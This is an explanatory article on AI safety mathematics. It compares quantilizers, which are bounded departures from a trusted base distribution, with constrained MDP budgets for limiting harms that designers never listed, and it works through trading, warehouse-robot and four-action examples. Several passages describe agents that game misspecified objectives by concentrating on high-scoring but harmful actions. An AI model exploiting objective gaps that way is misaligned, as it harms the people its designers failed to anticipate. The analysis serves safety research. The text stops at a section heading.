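# Bounding every cost or only the listed ones: quantilizers and constrained Markov decision processes compared

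## Background: base behaviour, costs and decisions over many steps

Quantilizers and constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) are two methods for limiting the harm that an artificial agent does while it pursues a stated objective. The harm can arise because the objective a designer writes down, such as profit or clicks, leaves out other things the designer cares about, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to avoid damaging them.

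Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, compare such a designer to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved because his food did too. In their worked example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. They put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. Attention and screen space are finite, so more of one good eventually means less of another. As the system optimises, its total value to the designers rises at first, then levels off and falls. If the optimisation settles, every good left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. Whether that is a disaster depends largely on how low those levels are, and the paper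 gives conditions under which the loss has no limit.

A quantilizer imitates a trusted pattern of behaviour but favours actions that score well, while an agent in a CMDP may do anything that keeps the expected total of each named harm within its budget. Comparing them raises the questions of how far constraints can protect against harms that nobody named, and how much that protection reduces performance.

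### A single decision

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* page lists a forum post by Taylor on the subject from 28 September of that year. MIRI announced the full paper that November in *New paper*, and Taylor presented it in 2016 at *AI, Ethics, and Society*, a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

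A quantilizer is built from a base distribution, which gives each available action a probability and is meant to describe behaviour that people already trust. MIRI suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to perform it. The mathematics works for any distribution, but a guarantee that compares the agent with an untrustworthy one gives little assurance.

A cost function c gives each action a an amount of harm c(a), which is zero or more. One way to build such a function is to compare each action with doing nothing: the cost is the amount by which the action leaves matters worse, or zero if it leaves them no worse. On this definition an action earns no credit for its benefits. The expected cost of an agent that picks actions with probabilities P(a) is the average of c, weighted by those probabilities:

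E_P[c] = Σ P(a) · c(a), summed over all actions a.

The designer need not know what c is. It may stand for a harm that has occurred to nobody.

A quantilizer has one setting, a fraction q greater than 0 and at most 1. It ranks the actions by expected utility, the average score each would earn on the stated objective. It then keeps the best fraction q of the base distribution, measured by probability rather than number of actions, and samples from that part in its original proportions.

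MIRI's announcement gives the example of an agent that trades on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose the agent has ten trading plans to choose from, and human traders pick each one a tenth of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 keeps the two plans with the highest expected profit and picks each half the time, five times as often as the human traders do. Suppose also that the most profitable plan would cause a crash and has a cost of 100, while every other plan has a cost of 0. The expected cost is then 10 for the human traders, 50 for the quantilizer, and 100 for a maximiser, which always picks the most profitable plan.

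The cutoff can also fall partway through a plan's base probability. With q = 0.25, the two best plans get a probability of 0.4 each and the third gets the remaining 0.2.

In every case the quantilizer obeys a ratio cap: it takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. The bound on cost follows from this cap. For every non-negative cost function,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the base distribution.

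In the trading example, both sides of the bound equal 50. MIRI states the same bound for smaller fractions: sampling from the top 10% of actions has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost, and sampling from the top 1% has at most 100 times. This is a *cost-agnostic guarantee*, because it holds for every cost function in a very wide class and the designer does not have to know which one is true. The bound is also relative, so the protection it gives depends on the base distribution's expected harm. If that harm is tiny, 100 times as much may still be tiny, but if it is large, even a limit of five times as much gives little protection.

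The choice of q sets how much risk the designer accepts in return for a higher score. As Carey (2019) describes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the agent reproduces the base distribution at q = 1. As q shrinks towards 0, the agent comes to choose the highest-scoring action among those with a nonzero base probability, however small. It never chooses an action with a base probability of zero at any value of q.

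### Decisions over many steps

Most tasks involve more than one choice, and each choice affects which ones come later. Carey treats the agent's entire way of behaving as one action, so the definitions above apply unchanged. The alternative is to model the individual steps, usually as a Markov decision process (MDP).

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state and depend only on s and a. The reward function r(s, a) gives the score for taking action a in state s. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A base policy is the counterpart of the base distribution and describes the trusted behaviour over many steps. For example, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used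 a common model of human driving as the base policy for automated cars in a traffic simulation.

A process without a fixed end needs some way to keep totals finite, and discounting is the standard one. A reward or cost at step t counts for γ^t of its face value, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a harm ten steps ahead counts for about a third of the same harm now. Laidlaw and colleagues also multiply the discounted total by 1 − γ, which makes the weights on all the steps add up to one and turns the total into a weighted average per step. For a cost function c(s, a), which now depends on the state as well as the action, the expected total on this scale is

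J(π, c) = (1 − γ) · E_π[c(s_0, a_0) + γ·c(s_1, a_1) + γ²·c(s_2, a_2) + …],

where E_π is the average over the courses of events that can follow when the agent uses policy π.

The same quantity has a second form. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state taking each action:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a), summed over all steps t.

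These shares are never negative and they add up to one. To get from the first form of the total to the second, take the expected cost at step t. It is the sum, over all pairs of a state and an action, of the probability of being at that pair at step t multiplied by the cost of the pair. Multiply by (1 − γ)·γ^t, add up over all steps, and collect the terms that belong to each pair. The factor in front of c(s, a) is then exactly μ_π(s, a), so

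J(π, c) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · c(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a).

Expected reward follows the same formula, with r in place of c. The formula has the same form as the expected cost of a single decision, with state-action pairs replacing actions and occupancy replacing probabilities. For fixed costs, a policy affects the expected total cost only through its occupancy measure.

We can apply the formula to a two-state example adapted from Szepesvári (2020), *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. A robot starts on the left side of a warehouse. At each step it can wait or cross to the right side, where it then stays permanently. Waiting earns no reward, while crossing and every later step on the right each earn a reward of 1. Crossing also has a cost of 1, which represents the danger to people in the aisle, and γ is 0.9.

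| Policy | Waiting | Crossing | On the right | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Never cross | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three middle columns give the occupancy measure. The reward is the crossing share plus the right-hand share, and the cost is the crossing share.

### Adding budgets

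A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions and a budget for each. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected total of every cost within its budget. With cost functions c_1 to c_m and budgets d_1 to d_m, the problem is to

maximise J(π, r) over policies π, subject to J(π, c_i) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, m.

The budgets here are on the same per-step scale as J. Many authors leave out the factor 1 − γ and use proportionally larger budgets, which gives an equivalent problem. If the designer knows the transition probabilities and there are not too many states and actions, the designer can solve the problem with linear programming, because the reward and the costs are both weighted sums of occupancies.

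If the warehouse robot has a budget of 0.05 for crossing, it can neither cross at once nor toss a fair coin. Its best policy is to cross with probability 1/11 at each step, which uses up the budget exactly and earns a reward of 0.5.

The cost functions in the problem are the *listed costs*. Typical examples in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) are a signal that the agent has entered an unsafe state and a measure of damage. An *unlisted cost* is any harm that the designer has not written into the problem, such as wear on the warehouse floor. A solution to a CMDP comes with a *cost-specific guarantee*, a bound on the expected total of each listed cost. The formula has no term for floor wear, so a solution keeps it low only by chance.

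Budgets only partly help a designer who cannot write a complete objective. Szepesvári points out that people find most problems easiest to state with several objectives, such as safety, efficiency and comfort in the software of a driverless car. With a separate budget for collisions, the designer does not have to decide how many minutes of travel time a collision is worth. But the designer still has to think of collisions, and Laidlaw and colleagues say that constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward function to specifying the constraints.

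The CMDP framework comes from engineering problems in which the relevant quantities are mostly known in advance. The standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), deals with a single controller that has several aims, including short delays, few losses and high throughput. One chapter covers controlling the flow and service of a single queue. *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) had already used occupancy measures to treat discounted problems. Kushwaha and colleagues call the CMDP the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error under safety requirements.

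### Costs that add up and costs that do not

The occupancy formula applies only when the harm is an *additive cost*, which is a sum of separate amounts for each step. A *whole-course cost* depends on the full sequence of steps and cannot always be split into such a sum.

A person can choose whether to take a sleeping pill at nine in the evening and whether to drink several glasses of whisky at ten. The money spent is additive, because it is the price of the pill plus the price of the whisky. For the danger, we assume for simplicity that either one alone does no harm but the two together do great harm. An additive cost would have to assign zero to the pill and zero to the whisky, because each is harmless alone, so it would also assign zero to the two together.

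Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that, in some environments, no reward function defined step by step can rank whole sequences of states and actions in the order that some preferences require. The same limit applies to costs, because a cost is a reward with its sign reversed.

A designer can sometimes make a non-additive cost additive by recording more in the state. If the state at ten o'clock records whether the person has taken the pill, the model can assign the harm to drinking in that state. This requires the designer to know which past events matter, which they don't for an unlisted cost. Recording the entire past would cover every case, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. With only two options at each step, twenty steps allow more than a million histories.

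## Why the quantilizer's bound holds for every cost function

The quantilizer's bound follows from the ratio cap in two lines. Write D(a) for the probability that the base distribution gives to action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability. The cap is Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, so for any non-negative cost function c,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a)

≤ Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · E_D[c].

The second line comes from multiplying both sides of each action's cap by c(a) and adding up the results. This works as long as no c(a) is negative. The cost can be enormous for one action and zero for a nearly identical one, and it can depend on facts that neither the designer nor the agent knows.

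The proof relies only on the cap, so the bound covers any agent that obeys it. Taylor stated the bound in this general form in *Learning a concept using only positive examples* (2015), a forum post about a machine that learns to make burritos from human-made examples. Taylor measures how far a new distribution departs from the natural one in "bits of unnaturalness", the base-2 logarithm of the largest ratio between an item's new probability and its natural one. With b bits, the expected cost is at most 2^b times the natural distribution's. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 uses at most one bit, and one with q = 0.01 uses at most about 6.6. These figures are for a single choice, which may be of an entire policy. If an agent quantilizes many choices separately, the ratios can multiply.

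### From the bound back to the cap

The cap is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose an agent picks actions with probabilities P(a), and the designer requires that

E_P[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_D[c] for every non-negative cost function c.

Taylor calls this requirement the *conservative cost constraint*. It implies the ratio cap for each of the ten trading plans. For example, suppose the cost function equals 1 for the fourth plan and 0 for all the others. The agent's expected cost is then P(fourth plan), and the base distribution's is D(fourth plan). The requirement becomes P(fourth plan) ≤ D(fourth plan)/q, which is the ratio cap for that plan. The same argument works for every other plan. It also shows that the agent may never take an action with a base probability of zero.

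A quantilizer therefore already solves a constrained problem, maximising expected utility subject to one constraint for every possible cost function. Each constraint's budget is 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost. There are infinitely many constraints, but in the trading example ten of them imply all the rest. Any cost function on the ten plans is a weighted sum of the ten cost functions that each penalise a single plan, with the costs c(a) as the weights. Because these weights are never negative, an agent that meets the ten single-plan constraints also meets the constraint for every other cost function.

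The designer of a quantilizer does not need to know the cost function, because the base distribution sets a budget for every cost function at once. In a CMDP, the designer sets each budget by hand.

### Why no other agent under the cap scores higher

Suppose the ten trading plans have expected profits of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. With q = 0.2, no plan may have a probability above 0.5. The agent does best by giving the best plan a probability of 0.5 and the second-best plan the remaining 0.5. This is the quantilizer, and its expected profit is 9.5. The human traders earn 5.5 on average.

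The general proof moves probability from worse actions to better ones. If an agent gives some probability to an action while a better one is below its cap, moving a little probability to the better one raises expected utility without exceeding any cap. The agent can repeat this until every action better than the worst one it uses is at its cap. It then takes the best actions, whose base probabilities add up to q, at 1/q times their base probability. If the last action's cap is more than the probability that remains, that action gets only the remainder. MIRI, announcing Taylor's paper, described quantilization as optimal among the strategies that are low-cost in this sense.

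A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* considers this optimality theorem the important part of Taylor's work, more so than the general idea of keeping an agent close to a safe policy. If a designer knows only that the cost is non-negative and that the base policy's expected cost is limited, no method gets more reward than a quantilizer for the same worst-case expected cost.

The forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* asks why a quantilizer keeps the most extreme actions, and why it samples when it could always take the action at the 99th percentile. The theorem explains both choices. In the trading example, an agent that always picked the second-best plan would break the cap, because if that plan were the one that causes a crash, the agent's expected cost would be ten times the human traders', not five. An agent that dropped the best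 plan and sampled from the second and third would obey the cap, but it would earn 8.5 instead of 9.5 with no better guarantee.

Cutting off the top makes sense only if the designer knows more about where the harm lies. One reply to the question describes assumptions under which cutting off the top is optimal, because the stated objective becomes unreliable faster towards the extreme. If the designer knows the full distribution of the errors, always taking one particular percentile can be best, though small mistakes about that distribution sometimes change the right percentile a lot.

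### When the bound is exact

The quantilizer's expected cost equals the bound when every costly action is one that it takes at its cap. In the trading example with q = 0.2, this happens if either of the two best plans causes the crash. If the fifth-best plan causes it, the expected cost is 0. If every plan has a cost of 10, the quantilizer's expected cost is 10, the same as the human traders'.

So the quantilizer's expected cost can be anywhere from zero to the bound of 1/q times the base cost. How pessimistic the bound is depends on whether harm tends to be concentrated among the highest-scoring actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a reason to expect that it often is. It treats the cost as the amount by which the stated objective overestimates an action's true value. The two may agree well for typical actions, but strong optimisation can push an agent towards actions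 where they don't. In the worst case, the entire overestimate falls on the top fraction that the quantilizer keeps.

### What the bound depends on

To get an absolute limit from the bound, the designer needs a figure for the base distribution's expected cost. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Kosoy assumes an unknown non-negative cost whose expected value under the base distribution is at most 1, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q. Demski and Garrabrant use the same relation to choose the fraction q, by dividing the base distribution's expected error by the largest acceptable expected error. If those figures are 0.01 and 0.2, then q = 0.05. But if the base distribution's expected error is really 0.1, the bound on the same quantilizer's expected error is 2, ten times the limit the designer intended. Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone would estimate the base error and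 where trusted distributions come from. They also warn that loosening the setting will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

The guarantee also cannot fall below the base distribution's own expected cost. If a cost function equals 1 for every action, every agent has an expected cost of 1, so no agent can have a lower expected cost than the base distribution on every cost function. The only way to have an expected cost no higher than the base distribution's on every cost function is to copy the base distribution exactly. A quantilizer is therefore not a remedy for harm that people already do routinely.

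A base distribution also has to be useful. Taylor and colleagues (2016) say the main problem with quantilizers is finding a distribution that is safe to sample from, but in which a random action from the top 1% is likely to solve the task. Human behaviour probably meets both conditions for stacking blocks, but it may not for curing cancer, since few of the things people ordinarily do would come close to success. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers because they are expected to lose too much performance to be cost-effective.

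The agent may also have the wrong distribution. Designers usually have a model trained to imitate trusted people, so D(a) in the proof is the model's probability and not the people's. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain why the difference matters in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out actions that the people would never take, so it gives those actions some probability, which an optimising agent can increase. Suppose the people never take a certain action with a cost of 1,000,000, but the imitator gives it one chance in 10,000. That action adds nothing to the people's expected cost, 100 to the imitator's, and up to 10,000 to that of a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

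Cohen and colleagues prove their main theorem for a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which restricts the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probabilities and the imitator's, whereas the ratio cap restricts the largest ratio. They show that after an unprecedented event with a short description, some policy with nearly the highest possible reward has only a small divergence from an ideal Bayesian imitator, however safe the people were. This is because such an imitator assigns some probability to that policy. A ratio cap would also permit the policy if q were no larger than that probability. But the probability halves with every extra bit needed to describe the policy and the event, so with a moderate q the agent could follow the policy only with small probability. The simpler worry about the imitator's expected cost applies at any q below 1. As a remedy, they propose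 an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, although they had no practical version to test.

### Hidden benefits as well as hidden harms

Costs so far have been nonnegative, so an action could be worse than the stated objective suggests but never better. Carey drops this restriction. In a *robust reward problem*, the true performance of an action is U(a) + I(a), where U is the stated reward and I is a hidden reward that may be positive or negative. The agent knows U and has demonstrations from a distribution D. All it knows about I is that the demonstrators' expected hidden reward is at least −k, for some positive k. The reasoning is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but will still do them properly when demonstrating.

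The agent then looks for the strategy with the highest guaranteed performance, which is its expected performance under the worst hidden reward that fits these conditions. The best strategy depends on the limits on I. In the table, c is zero or positive, and E_Q[U] is the quantilizer's expected stated reward.

| Limits on the hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
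|---|---|---|
| Never above c, no lower limit | Quantilizing | E_Q[U] − k/q − c·(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c, no upper limit | Full optimisation or imitation, whichever guarantees more | max U − c, or E_D[U] − k |
| None | Imitation | E_D[U] − k |

The first row follows from the bound already proved. If I(a) is never above c, then c − I(a) is never negative and can serve as a cost. Its expected value is at most c + k for the demonstrators, and so at most (c + k)/q for the quantilizer. Rearranging gives the formula in the table. Taylor's original case is c = 0, where the hidden reward is never positive. Allowing some hidden benefit weakens the guarantee, because the demonstrators' hidden benefits can offset larger hidden harms, and a limit on their average hidden loss then constrains the worst actions less. With q = 0.1 and k = 1, the largest expected hidden loss is 10 if c = 0 and 19 if c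 = 1.

Carey also shows that no strategy improves on the best quantilizer in this case. The worst hidden reward puts all the loss on the action whose probability the agent has raised most relative to the demonstrators, and gives every other action the maximum c. If an agent takes any action that the demonstrators never take, its worst-case performance has no lower limit. Many methods that add an imitation bonus to the reward and then pick the single best action therefore have no worst-case guarantee, because in a continuous range of actions the demonstrators take each one with probability zero.

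The best value of q depends on how quickly the stated reward rises towards the top. With the ten trading plans, c = 0 and k = 0.5, the best choice is q = 0.3, where the guarantee is 7.33, compared with 5 for both imitation (q = 1) and q = 0.1. With k = 5, the best choice is imitation.

In the second row, an action's hidden loss is at most c, but its hidden benefit has no limit. The worst hidden reward for a quantilizer can therefore put a loss of c on every action it keeps and a large benefit on the actions it drops, so that the demonstrators' average still looks acceptable. Since the quantilizer may lose c in any case, it would do better to take the action with the highest stated reward. With the ten plans and c = 3, full optimisation guarantees 7, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 guarantees 6, and imitation with k = 0.5 guarantees 5. If c were 20, full optimisation would guarantee −10, and imitation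 would be better.

If the hidden reward has no upper or lower limit, an agent that departs even slightly from the demonstrators can do arbitrarily badly. Such an agent takes some action more often than they do and another less often. The hidden reward can make the first action extremely harmful and the second extremely beneficial, in proportions that leave the demonstrators' average reward unchanged.

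Taylor had raised a practical version of this problem in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. Making a burrito could conceivably change history for the worse, so even ordinary actions may have a very high expected cost. People tolerate this because distant benefits are just as likely and, on average, cancel the harms. A cost function that counts only harms misses this cancellation. Suppose half of all ordinary actions eventually do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. The base distribution then has an expected cost of 500 but a net effect of zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. Its expected cost would be 1,000, the most the bound allows, and its net effect would be a loss of 1,000.

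This happens only if the ranking by expected utility correlates with the distant harms. If the two are unrelated, the harms and benefits still cancel. But the bound doesn't rule out a connection, and Taylor thought a superintelligent system might be able to predict which ordinary actions would turn out well and which badly. MIRI's list of cases that quantilizers handle poorly therefore includes base distributions whose ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Taylor suggested limiting how far a computation can take advantage of such distant effects, but did not have a way to do it.

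## What a constrained MDP promises, and about which costs

A quantilizer's guarantee comes from a cap on how often it takes each action. A CMDP has no such cap, so any protection it gives must come from its budgets. The linear program behind a CMDP, whose unknowns are the occupancies μ(s, a), shows what the budgets limit.

Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, gives the program for minimising a main cost. For maximising reward it becomes:

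maximise Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a), subject to

- budgets: Σ μ(s, a) · c_i(s, a) ≤ d_i for each listed cost c_i;
- flow equations: Σ_a μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ν(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · μ(s′, a′) for each state s;
- non-negativity: μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state and action.

Here ν(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. The flow equations require the time spent in each state to equal the time from starting there plus the time from moving there on a later step. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the occupancies of some policy.

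In the warehouse robot example, w, x and y are the occupancies of waiting, crossing and being on the right. With γ = 0.9, the flow equation for the left side is w + x = 0.1 + 0.9w, and the one for the right side is y = 0.9x + 0.9y, so y = 9x. The reward x + y is therefore 10x, so the optimal policy uses the whole crossing budget of 0.05, which gives x = 0.05 and w = 0.5. Dividing each occupancy by the total for its state gives the policy, which crosses from the left with probability 0.05/0.55 = 1/11.

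An exact solution earns at least as much reward as any other policy within the budgets, including policies that remember the entire past. The guarantee on the listed costs is also absolute. A budget of 0.05 stays 0.05 however often people cross the aisle, so the designer of a CMDP, unlike the designer of a quantilizer, can require less harm than people now cause. If no policy can meet the budgets, the linear program has no solution, and the designer finds this out before the agent acts.

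### What learning algorithms guarantee

Linear programming is usually impractical for agents that control robots or play video games, because there are too many states and the transition probabilities are unknown. These agents instead learn a policy from experience, which gives weaker guarantees.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced the first general method for neural-network policies with a guarantee at every training update. Each update looks for a better policy close to the current one and predicts its listed costs from data that the current policy generated. The prediction is slightly off, because the new policy will visit different states. On the per-step scale, the new policy's expected cost is at most

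d_i + √(2δ) · γ · ε_i / (1 − γ),

where δ is the largest average KL divergence allowed between the two policies. To find ε_i, let the new policy choose one action and the old policy all later ones. The largest resulting change in expected future cost, over all states, is ε_i.

The bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_i = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 1.4. If no step can cost more than 1, the bound rules out nothing. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that the bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ shrinks to match, and that it doesn't account for errors in estimating costs from samples.

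More recent guarantees are stronger but rely on more assumptions. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, consider a task with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a single listed cost. Their algorithm returns a policy that, with high probability, stays within the budget and earns a reward within ε of the best possible. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs S·A·H⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the gap between the budget and the lowest achievable cost. Halving that gap quadruples the number of episodes. If the designer accepts a violation of up to ε, S·A·H³/ε² episodes are enough, about as many as the same task needs without a budget.

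That guarantee applies to the policy the algorithm returns at the end. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove one that covers every episode of learning. Their agent starts with a cautious policy that already meets the budget. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. If the world is as smooth as they assume and the agent's uncertainty estimates are accurate, every episode meets the budget with a probability the designer can set.

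The cautious policy resembles a base policy, but its role is narrower because only the listed cost can trigger it. A warehouse robot of this kind could depart from the cautious policy by any amount, even if that wore out the floor, as long as its estimated crossing cost stayed low.

In practice, many agents use simpler primal-dual methods. These multiply each listed cost by a weight and subtract it from the reward, raising the weight when the cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) explain in *CSPO* that because the weight reacts late, training can swing between unsafe and overcautious behaviour and exceed the budget for long periods. Their method returns to the budget faster, but they prove only that it approaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer help, which need not be the best policy.

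### Wrong models and rare disasters

Even an exact solution can exceed its budgets if the transition probabilities are wrong. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a drone that runs out of battery and crashes because its model was inaccurate. A robust CMDP requires the policy to meet every budget under every transition model in a chosen set. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) trains the policy against an adversary that picks the transitions.

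This protection makes the problem harder to solve because the worst transition model depends on the policy, so the problem is no longer a simple linear program. Varagapriya considers only policies that depend on the current state alone, and notes that this restriction can rule out the best robust policy.

A limit on the expected total cost can also allow rare disasters. A policy with a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred and zero in the others has an expected cost of 1, the same as a policy with a cost of 1 in every run. Tangri and Calliess instead limit the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. A stricter alternative is to limit the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost over the worst few per cent of runs.

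The Canary method needs only the mean and variance of the total cost. Suppose the threshold is 10, the mean is 4 and the designer accepts a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. Canary requires a standard deviation of at most about 1.4, which keeps that chance within 5% whatever the shape of the distribution. In the paper's experiments, Canary was the only method that reliably met the limit in all three test environments.

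Robust and tail-sensitive CMDPs both strengthen the guarantee for listed costs, but they add no protection against unlisted ones such as floor wear.

### What follows for an unlisted cost

A budget for one harm can still limit another by accident. Let c be an unlisted cost. The highest expected total of c under any policy that meets the budgets is the solution of the same linear program, with c in place of the reward. Every linear program has a dual, a minimisation problem that gives the same value whenever the original has a solution. Here the dual is:

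minimise Σ λ_i · d_i + (1 − γ) · Σ ν(s) · v(s), subject to

Σ λ_i · c_i(s, a) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≥ c(s, a) for each state and action.

The weights λ_i cannot be negative, and the numbers v(s), one for each state, can have either sign. Hong and Tewari (2024) explain in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* that the dual variables of an MDP's flow equations can be read as a value function. Here, v(s) is the most the agent could accumulate from state s onwards if its reward were c minus the weighted listed costs.

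The proof that this is an upper bound resembles the one for the quantilizer. For any policy within the budgets, multiplying the inequality for each state and action by the policy's occupancy of that pair and summing gives J(π, c) on the right-hand side. On the left, the terms in the listed costs add up to at most Σ λ_i · d_i, because each cost is within its budget, and the flow equations reduce the terms in v to (1 − γ) · Σ ν(s) · v(s). So J(π, c) is at most the quantity that the dual minimises.

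Suppose the warehouse floor wears only while the robot is on the right, by 1 unit per step. The robot cannot get there without crossing, and each unit of crossing leads to nine units of time on the right. The crossing budget of 0.05 therefore limits expected wear to 0.45. The dual gives the same answer, with a weight of λ = 9 on crossing, v = 0 on the left and v = 10 on the right. If waiting causes the wear instead, the robot can wait forever without using any of its budget, so the bound is 1, the highest possible value. A listed cost protects against an unlisted one only if the agent can't do much of the unlisted harm without also adding to the listed cost.

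The CMDP's bound does not depend on how much harm the base policy does. Setting every λ_i to zero and every v(s) to c's highest value divided by 1 − γ satisfies all the inequalities and gives a bound equal to c's highest value. The bound is lower only if the budgets or the transitions keep the agent away from the most harmful states and actions. If an action does enormous harm but people hardly ever take it, the base policy's expected cost may be tiny, which keeps the quantilizer's bound small but does not lower the CMDP's bound.

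To calculate the CMDP's bound, the designer must also know c for every state and action, and a designer who knew that could list c as a constrained cost.

### Why the best policy tends to concentrate

The dual bound covers every policy within the budgets, and the highest-reward policy might do less harm than the most harmful one. But the highest-reward policy's structure makes it likely to frequently take actions that the base policy rarely takes.

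If a linear program of this kind has a solution, at least one optimal solution lies at a corner of the set of allowed occupancies. At a corner, the number of nonzero occupancies is at most the number of flow equations for the visited states plus the number of budgets. Each visited state needs at least one action with a nonzero occupancy, so K budgets leave at most K extra actions across all the states. The agent therefore randomises in at most K states and always takes the same action in each of the others.

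*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a 1996 result by Feinberg and Shwartz that, with a single constraint, at most one state requires a random choice between two actions. The warehouse robot fits this pattern, since it has one budget and randomises only on the left. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a version of this result for long-run average costs, where an agent can reach the optimum by choosing at random, at the start, among a few policies that never randomise. The number of policies needed is at most one more than the number of budgets the optimum uses up.

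If a CMDP has a thousand states and three budgets, some optimal policy takes a single action with certainty in at least 997 of the states. If people take that action in one of those states only once in a thousand visits, an agent following the policy takes it a thousand times as often as they do. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses a single action could take it at most a hundred times as often as people do.

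### The two guarantees on the same four actions

A single choice among four actions shows how the two guarantees differ. The CMDP agent has a budget of 0.8 for the listed cost, and the quantilizer has q = 0.2. The last two columns give the probability that each agent chooses each action.

| Action | Base probability | Utility | Listed cost | Unlisted cost | CMDP | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
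| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.05 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The CMDP agent can give B, C and D a total probability of at most 0.8. Since D has the highest utility of the three, the agent puts all 0.8 on D and the rest on A. The quantilizer keeps the best fifth of the base distribution, which consists of C and D, and multiplies their probabilities by five.

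| | Base distribution | CMDP | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.2 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| Expected listed cost | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Expected unlisted cost | 1 | 16 | 5 |

The CMDP agent earns more reward and stays within its budget, but it takes D 16 times as often as people do, so its unlisted cost is 16 times theirs. This is the worst unlisted cost the budget allows, because in the dual, a weight of λ = 20 on the listed cost and v = 0 give an upper bound of 20 × 0.8 = 16.

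The quantilizer keeps the unlisted cost, a harm the CMDP agent's designer never thought of, down to 5, exactly its bound of five times the base level. The CMDP agent meets the budget for the listed cost, but the quantilizer exceeds that budget because it never takes A, the only action with no listed cost. The quantilizer's bound for the listed cost is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is useless because no action has a listed cost above 1.

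The difference grows when people take D less often. If they take D only once in 2,000 choices and replace the rest with A, their expected unlisted cost falls to 0.01 and the quantilizer's bound falls to 0.05. The CMDP agent still takes D with probability 0.8, so its expected unlisted cost remains 16.

A stricter budget helps in this example only because D has a listed cost. With a budget of 0.25, the CMDP agent would take D a quarter of the time, as the quantilizer does, and its utility would fall to 3.25. But the designer would have no reason to choose 0.25 without knowing about the unlisted harm. If D had no listed cost, the agent would always take it, whatever the budget. The designer could also give each action its own cost and budget, which is a different use of the CMDP.

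### Is it realistic to list the costs?

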